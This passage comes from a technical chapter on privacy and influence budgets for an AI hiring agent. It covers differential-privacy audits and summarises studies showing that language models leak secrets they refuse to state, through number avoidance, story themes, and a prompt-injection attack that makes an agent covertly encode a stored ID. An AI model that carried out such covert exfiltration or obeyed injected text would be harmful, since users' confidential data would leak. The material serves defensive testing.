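Separate budgets fail when recipients share what they learn. If two applicants each have a budget of 7 bits, each has at most a 1.3% chance of guessing the four-digit code. Together they may have 14 bits, enough to identify the code with certainty. OCELOT therefore keeps one total for all recipients. Pooling what they received still helped attackers, who recovered the secret 1.2% of the time with one recipient, 6.8% with four and 11.9% with eight.

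One hostile applicant can use up a shared budget and leave nothing for the others. The employer can set a small limit for each applicant within the shared total, but an applicant with several accounts can still take more than one share.

New sessions create the same problem as new recipients. OCELOT's budget applies to one task and resets for the next. An applicant who gets 10 bits in each of two conversations has 20 bits, more than the code contains. The employer should attach the budget to the secret and keep a running total for as long as the secret is in use. Deleting the agent's memory doesn't restore the budget, because the applicant still has the earlier e-mails.

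The budget can be reset if the employer replaces the secret code with a new random one, because the old e-mails reveal nothing about the new code. A person's medical history or date of birth can't be replaced, so a single budget has to cover every future use of it.

### When the budget is spent

If a message would exceed the budget, OCELOT tries less and less precise versions, ending with one that leaves the sensitive part out. Some tasks don't allow this. For example, an airline needs the passenger's exact name, so the program has to stop or ask the user. If the user approves the message, the ledger should still count it against the budget, because approval doesn't change how much the recipient learns.

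The hiring agent can repeat an earlier answer word for word without revealing anything more, as long as the decision to repeat it doesn't depend on the secret. Writing a new answer to the same question can reveal more. Beyond that, the safest course is to remove the secret, and any notes based on it, from everything the agent can read. The agent can then keep arranging interviews without revealing more about the code.

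The timing and wording of a refusal must not depend on the secret. If the ledger deducted more for codes above 5000, an applicant could learn whether the code was above 5000 by counting the e-mails before the first refusal. The program should set each deduction based on the type of information and the question, without using the secret's value, and send the same refusal every time.

The equivalent step for an influence budget is to stop using the untrusted source. Once an applicant's documents have had all the influence the employer allows, the agent must make any further decisions without them or pass those decisions to a person.

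## Testing whether a claimed limit holds

A proof gives an upper bound on influence or leakage, and an attack gives a lower bound. If a proof limits ε to 2 and an attack shows that ε is at least 1.2, the true value lies between them. If the attack gives a lower bound of 3, the proof is wrong, the program doesn't match the proof, or the tester drew an unlucky sample.

A failed attack is much weaker evidence about a claimed limit than a successful one. For example, the attacks on DP-Fusion's medical paraphrases did worse than random guessing, so they reveal little about what a better attacker could recover.

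### From error rates to a lower bound

Testing a limit on ε takes two groups of trials, one with the protected part in the input and one without it. After each trial, the tester looks only at the output and guesses whether the protected part was present. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of trials with the protected part in which the tester guesses "present", and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of trials without it in which the tester makes the same guess.

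The outputs that lead to a guess of "present" form a set, and a DP guarantee covers every set of outputs. Therefore

TPR ≤ e^ε × FPR + δ

and solving for ε gives

ε ≥ ln[(TPR − δ) / FPR]

Guesses of "absent" give a second bound in the same way, ε ≥ ln[(1 − FPR − δ) / (1 − TPR)]. *Canaries in the Bank* (2026) derives both bounds and uses the larger one.

Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues (2026), in *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models*, measured such rates for Claude Opus 4.6. They placed a random selection of stored memories about a user in the model's context and had it carry out routine writing tasks. A classifier trained on the model's outputs then guessed whether a particular memory had been in the context. At a false positive rate of 2.4%, its true positive rate was 14.0%. With δ at zero,

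ε ≥ ln(0.140 / 0.024) = 1.76

or about 1.8 before sampling error. The bound from "absent" guesses is only 0.13.

The lower bound of 1.8 on ε applies when adjacent contexts differ only in whether one memory is present. It also holds for any wider adjacency rule, such as one that lets the user's whole profile change, because the wider rule includes these pairs. A narrower rule gives a weaker bound. If a memory has 12 tokens and the claim concerns single tokens, the same rates give a lower bound of only 0.15 on ε per token. The rates also average over the other memories in the context, so the calculation assumes that these other memories vary in the same way whether or not the tested memory is present.

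The same trials can test a limit on total variation, which is always at least TPR − FPR. At its default threshold, the classifier had a true positive rate of 63.8% and a false positive rate of 31.9%. Total variation is therefore at least 0.32, but the lower bound on ε is only 0.69. A strict threshold with few false positives is better for testing ε, and a balanced one is better for testing total variation.

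### Sampling error and the choice of threshold

Measured rates differ from the true rates by chance, so a valid test uses the low end of the plausible range for the true positive rate and the high end for the false positive rate. Most audits calculate these bounds with the Clopper–Pearson method, which works directly from the binomial distribution. For 95% confidence overall, each bound must have 97.5% confidence.

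With 1,000 trials in each group, rates of 14.0% and 2.4% mean the true TPR is at least 11.9% and the true FPR is at most 3.6%, so ε is at least 1.2. With 250 trials in each group, the bound falls to 0.7, and with 10,000 it rises to 1.6. Fairoze and colleagues don't state how many trials their rates are based on, so it is unclear whether the rates would disprove a claimed ε of 1.

*UniAud* (2025) points out that the number of trials also limits how large an ε even a perfect attack can prove. An attacker who guesses correctly in all 100 trials per group shows only that ε is at least 3.3, and with 1,000 trials per group this lower bound rises to 5.6. Disproving a claimed ε of 8 takes about 11,000 trials per group. That is feasible when testing an agent's replies, but testing a training method requires training another model for each trial.

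One-run audits, which Steinke and colleagues introduced, require training only one model. The auditor prepares many test examples, flips a coin to decide whether to include each one, and trains the model. An attacker then guesses which examples the model saw. If ε is 1 and δ is zero, each guess has at most a 73% chance of being right, whatever the attacker learned from the other examples. The chance of getting 85 or more out of 100 right would be below 1% if the claim were true, so that result would be strong evidence against it.

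Testers can easily overstate their results by trying many thresholds and reporting the best one. The best result is usually partly luck, which an ordinary confidence interval doesn't account for. *Reliable Estimation of Differential Privacy under Selection Bias* (Dorseuil, Annamalai and colleagues, 2026) found this mistake in several published audits. When the results were recalculated, the uncorrected bounds exceeded the theoretical limits up to four times more often than their stated confidence allowed. Valid bounds were 5% to 93% smaller than the published ones.

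The next table shows the penalty for using each of several valid methods. The figures are for an assumed 1,000 trials per group and a chosen threshold that again gives rates of 14.0% and 2.4%.

| How the tester chooses the threshold | Lower bound on ε |
|---|---|
| Fixes it before seeing any results | 1.2 |
| Chooses it on half of the trials and tests it on the other half | 1.0 |
| Picks the best of 20 listed beforehand, with 1/20 of the allowed error for each | 0.9 |
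| Picks any threshold, using a bound that covers all of them at once | 0.4 |

An "empirical epsilon" from a software tool also needs checking. *PrivacyGuard* (2025) describes a method that calculates a 95% confidence interval at each threshold and reports the highest upper end of those intervals. This may be a sensible warning of risk, but it isn't a lower bound, so it cannot show that a claim is false.

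### Secrets in answers to ordinary requests

In their main experiment, Fairoze and colleagues tested whether a model can leak a secret that it refuses to state. They put a random number in the instructions of eight proprietary models and told the models never to reveal it. All eight refused every direct request. The researchers then sent only ordinary requests, such as asking for a list of random numbers, and trained a small language model to work out the secret from the replies.

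This decoder recovered two-digit secrets every time from Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. It recovered four-digit secrets in full 82% of the time from Claude Opus 4.6 and 44% from Gemini 3.1 Pro, compared with 0.01% by chance. On GPT-5.4 nano and Grok 4.1 Fast, the decoder did no better than chance at four digits or more, although both models leaked some information about one-digit secrets.

A success rate of 82% is 8,200 times the chance rate, so the replies had a min-entropy leakage of at least log₂ 8,200, or 13.0 bits, out of the 13.3 bits in the hiring agent's four-digit code. A budget that counted half a bit for each of these replies would have badly underestimated the leakage.

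The figures are the best results from many combinations of request and decoder, so they may be somewhat too high for the reason Dorseuil and colleagues describe. But choosing the best results cannot explain a rise from 0.01% to 82%. The kind of request matters more. Lists of numbers the same length as the secret leaked the most, while open-ended writing and short conversations leaked almost nothing about two-digit secrets. An interview invitation would probably reveal far less about the code than a page of random numbers.

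Even so, text other than numbers also leaked information. In another test, the researchers used 178 requests from real users and a one-digit secret, and deleted every digit from the replies before decoding them. From the remaining text, the best decoder identified the secret 61% of the time for Claude Opus 4.6 and 79% for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, compared with 10% by chance. Each rate comes from only 80 test cases, but both are much too high to be luck.

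### Avoidance as a clue

Fairoze and colleagues propose that the leakage comes from suppression, meaning that the model avoids the value it is protecting. Suppose a model protects the number 47 and lists 1,000 random two-digit numbers. If it chose evenly among all 100 without avoiding any, the chance that 47 never appeared would be about 0.004%, so its absence would be strong evidence that 47 is the secret.

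Two results support this explanation. When the context also contained unprotected numbers, the decoder recovered the protected number far above chance but did no better than chance on the others. Across the eight models, those that avoided the secret more also leaked more, with a rank correlation of 0.95. But most of that correlation comes from the gap between leaky and resistant models, and avoidance doesn't explain the order among the leakiest ones.

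Stricter instructions sometimes made the leak worse. For Claude Opus 4.6, the decoder identified 43% of digits under the usual instruction, 64% under a long formal confidentiality policy and 5% under a single casual sentence. The researchers trained the decoder only on replies written under the usual instruction, so the 5% may understate the leakage, but this cannot explain the higher rate under the formal policy. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the wording made little difference.

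Fairoze and colleagues also state in their abstract that more capable models leak more, but the evidence is mixed. Each successive version of the open model OLMo-3-32B-Think leaked at least as much as the one before. The remaining uncertainty about a two-digit secret fell from 2.91 bits before the later stages of training to 1.37 bits after them. The comparison across models is weaker, and Fairoze and colleagues call it suggestive. It relates a public ranking of eight models to how varied their numbers were, not to leakage itself, and the result is not statistically significant if either of two particular models is removed.

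The attacker must know which model the system uses and how many digits the secret has, and must be able to query that model freely beforehand. The system's instructions must also single out a value to protect. The attacker doesn't need the exact instructions or the model's token probabilities. Preparing the attack on two-digit secrets took at most 10,000 requests per model, which cost between $3 and $523 for the models with published costs, so an employer could afford to run the same test.

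Fairoze and colleagues also tested an active attack, in which a prompt injection makes an agent encode a stored identification number in harmless-looking features of its reply. The attack often recovered the whole number from agents that refused to state it when asked. A filter that searches outgoing text for the number would have missed the leak from Gemini 3.1 Pro, which never wrote the number out. The filter could have caught most of the leaks from Claude Opus 4.6, which stated the number openly in 69 of 70 trials while encoding it.

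### Stories that reveal an unnamed word

A model can reveal a secret word through a story's subject matter without using the word. Holtzman and West (2026), in *Can You Keep a Secret?*, gave models a secret word, told them not to mention it or hint at it, and asked for a short story. The word never appeared in any story, but when the secret was "violin", one story described a stringed instrument of glowing amber wood, played with a bow.

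A reader model then saw two stories written with different secret words and had to match a given word to its story. Guessing would be correct 50% of the time. The table shows how often each model correctly matched words to its own stories, first when the writer was told not to reveal the word, and then when it was told to avoid every theme or image associated with the word.

| Model | Told not to reveal | Told to avoid all associations |
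|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 79% | 27% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78% | 25% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 78% | 48% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70% | 26% |
| Grok 4 | 64% | 30% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 45% | 21% |
| GPT-5.4 | 42% | 9% |

A score far below 50% also reveals the secret, because an observer can reverse every answer. For GPT-5.4, this would turn 9% into 91%. When told to avoid the word, most models wrote about something conspicuously distant from it. Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, set at least 10 of its 15 avoidance stories in a lighthouse. When the secret was "lighthouse", it set the story in a hospital waiting room.

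The scores can also be converted into a bound on ε. Matching a word to one of two stories means deciding which way round two outputs go, and swapping them can change the odds by at most e^(2ε). An accuracy of A therefore requires

ε ≥ ½ ln[A / (1 − A)]

This gives 0.67 for Llama 4's 79% and 1.2 for GPT-5.4's reversed 91%. Two inputs count as adjacent here if they have the same instructions but a different secret word.

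The 420 comparisons for each model and instruction reuse the same 15 stories, so they aren't independent, and the reported significance tests overstate the certainty. The slight reversals for GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in the middle column could easily be chance. The evidence is stronger for the models that scored above 50%, because four of them also did so with two other sets of words.

Holtzman and West found no leakage in stories by the smallest Llama models, with 3 and 8 billion parameters, but the 70-billion-parameter model reached 84%. This fits the idea that more capable models leak more. However, the models usually read their own stories, so a small model's low score may be partly due to poor reading.

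The models leaked less when they had less freedom in what they wrote. When the researchers asked for a short joke, Claude Opus 4.6 told the same joke for 11 of its 15 secret words, and no model's jokes revealed the secret word. A fixed answer format limits leakage in the same way, although nothing here forces the model to keep repeating the joke.

### What a judge that only reads the text can miss

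Many tests of leakage ask a language model to judge whether a text states or implies the secret. Fairoze and colleagues compared their classifier with such a judge, based on DeepSeek-R1. At the same false positive rate of 2.4%, the judge detected 8.2% of the memories and the classifier detected 14.0%.

In one e-mail explaining a change in someone's productivity, both the judge and the classifier detected a memory about taking four days off work for court, because the e-mail mentioned it. Only the classifier detected a memory about reading two books on adoption, which the e-mail never mentioned. The comparison covers just one model and one user profile, but it shows that leakage can occur even when a judge detects none.

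The question the judge must answer also matters. Holtzman and West's readers did well without special training when they could compare two stories, but naming the word was much harder. Even with 20 guesses, Claude Opus 4.6 named it for only 14 of 30 stories and GPT-5.4 for only 1.

Huang et al. and Xie and Li also measured leakage by having language models read the text. A stricter test would run the agent many times, changing only the secret, and train a classifier to tell the outputs apart. The classifier should see everything a real observer would see, including any visible reasoning.

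### Testing influence on an agent's actions

To test an integrity limit, the tester changes the untrusted text and measures how the agent's actions change. Suppose an employer claims that no line in a CV can change the chance of ADVANCE by more than 10 percentage points. The tester runs the agent 1,000 times without an injected line, getting ADVANCE 100 times, and 1,000 times with the line, getting ADVANCE 270 times. Allowing for sampling error, the true rates are at most 12% without the line and at least 24% with it. They differ by at least 12 points, so the claim is false.

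*Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection* (2026) applies this idea to 450 tasks, each with a known correct action. In one task, an agent must send a contract to Alice. Its context contains her address from a trusted directory, but also an old memory and an untrusted note that name other recipients. If the agent's final call names Alice, that doesn't prove the note had no influence, because the trusted address may have outweighed the note.

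The audit therefore adds one statement at a time to a context that already contains the correct evidence. Some statements support the right choice and others compete with it. Each statement appears twice with the same wording and position, once labeled as coming from a trusted source and once from an untrusted source. The table shows how often each model chose the wrong tool or argument.

| Model | No added statement | Competing, untrusted | Competing, trusted |
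|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 3.6% | 3.0% | 3.9% |
| Qwen3-30B | 2.0% | 6.0% | 6.3% |
| Mistral-Small-3.2-24B | 1.0% | 2.7% | 4.5% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 6.1% | 7.4% | 14.7% |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 20.5% | 28.1% | 31.7% |
| All five | 6.7% | 9.5% | 12.2% |

A statement that competed with the right answer and was labelled untrusted raised the error rate by 2.8 percentage points on average. The models used the labels to some extent, since the same statements did more harm when they appeared to come from a trusted source. Changing only the label altered 5.4% of the choices when the statement competed with the right answer and 1.7% when the statement supported it. When the statement competed with the right answer, marking its source as untrusted changed 4.0% of the choices from wrong to right and 1.2% from right to wrong.

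Untrusted text had more influence when the correct evidence was incomplete. The researchers removed one piece of valid evidence and compared the agent's choices with and without the unauthorised competing text. The choices differed in 24.6% of cases. In one airline task, the user had authorised two bags, but an outdated preference listed four. Qwen3-4B chose two bags when it had both pieces of information, and four when the user's authorisation was removed. When the outdated preference was removed as well, it chose two again. In 2.4% of cases, the agent made an error only when the valid evidence was missing and the unauthorised text remained.

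An explicit rule about which sources have authority reduced errors caused by untrusted competing statements from 14.9% to 9.5%. The rule helped Mistral by 18 points but didn't help DeepSeek, so it wasn't a reliable barrier.

The percentages don't estimate how often deployed agents fail, because the researchers deliberately filled the tasks with conflicting evidence. The attacks were also mild, since nobody wrote the statements to defeat a particular model. An applicant who could test many wordings might succeed much more often. The source labels were only text in the prompt, so the results don't apply directly to systems such as FIDES, which enforce labels in ordinary code. A tester could still use the same method on such a system by changing an untrusted document and comparing the tool calls the system executes.

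### A checklist for judging a claim

*Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) as SP 800-226, presents the factors that bear on such a guarantee as a pyramid. The value of ε is at the top, the algorithms and their correctness and security are in the middle, and how an organisation collects data and whom it trusts with it are at the base. Each level depends on the ones below it. For example, a small ε on the hiring agent's e-mails does little to protect the salary ceiling if applicants can open the file that contains it.

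NIST gives the example of a vendor who promises that nobody will be able to re-identify a person in a database. A similar promise about AI might be that a hiring agent "satisfies differential privacy with ε = 1". Seven questions help to judge such a claim, and most of them apply equally to limits on influence:

1. What is the protected part? The claim should state whether it covers a token, a passage, a document or everything from one person, and whether adjacent inputs allow deletion or replacement. It should also explain what happens when the same secret appears elsewhere in the context.
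2. What is the measure? The claim should state whether it limits an average or the worst case, and the measure should suit the harm that the employer wants to prevent.
3. What does the limit allow? The employer should convert it into the outcome that matters, such as the highest chance of ADVANCE that an injected line could produce.
4. How many outputs does it cover? The claim should give a total that includes retries, new sessions and recipients who share what they learn.
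5. What does the proof assume? It may require correct labels, at most one corrupted passage, or models that don't share a fault. The employer should ask who checks each assumption and what protection remains if it fails.
6. Does the code match the proof? Dorseuil and colleagues list wrongly calibrated noise and faulty random sampling among the errors that break DP guarantees in practice. Established software needs checking too, and *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice* (2026) describes ways to audit DP libraries.
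7. Has anyone tried to break this particular system? The testers should have known how the defence works and adapted their attack to it. Their report should give the number of trials, both error rates and the way they chose the threshold, so that someone else can recalculate the lower bound.
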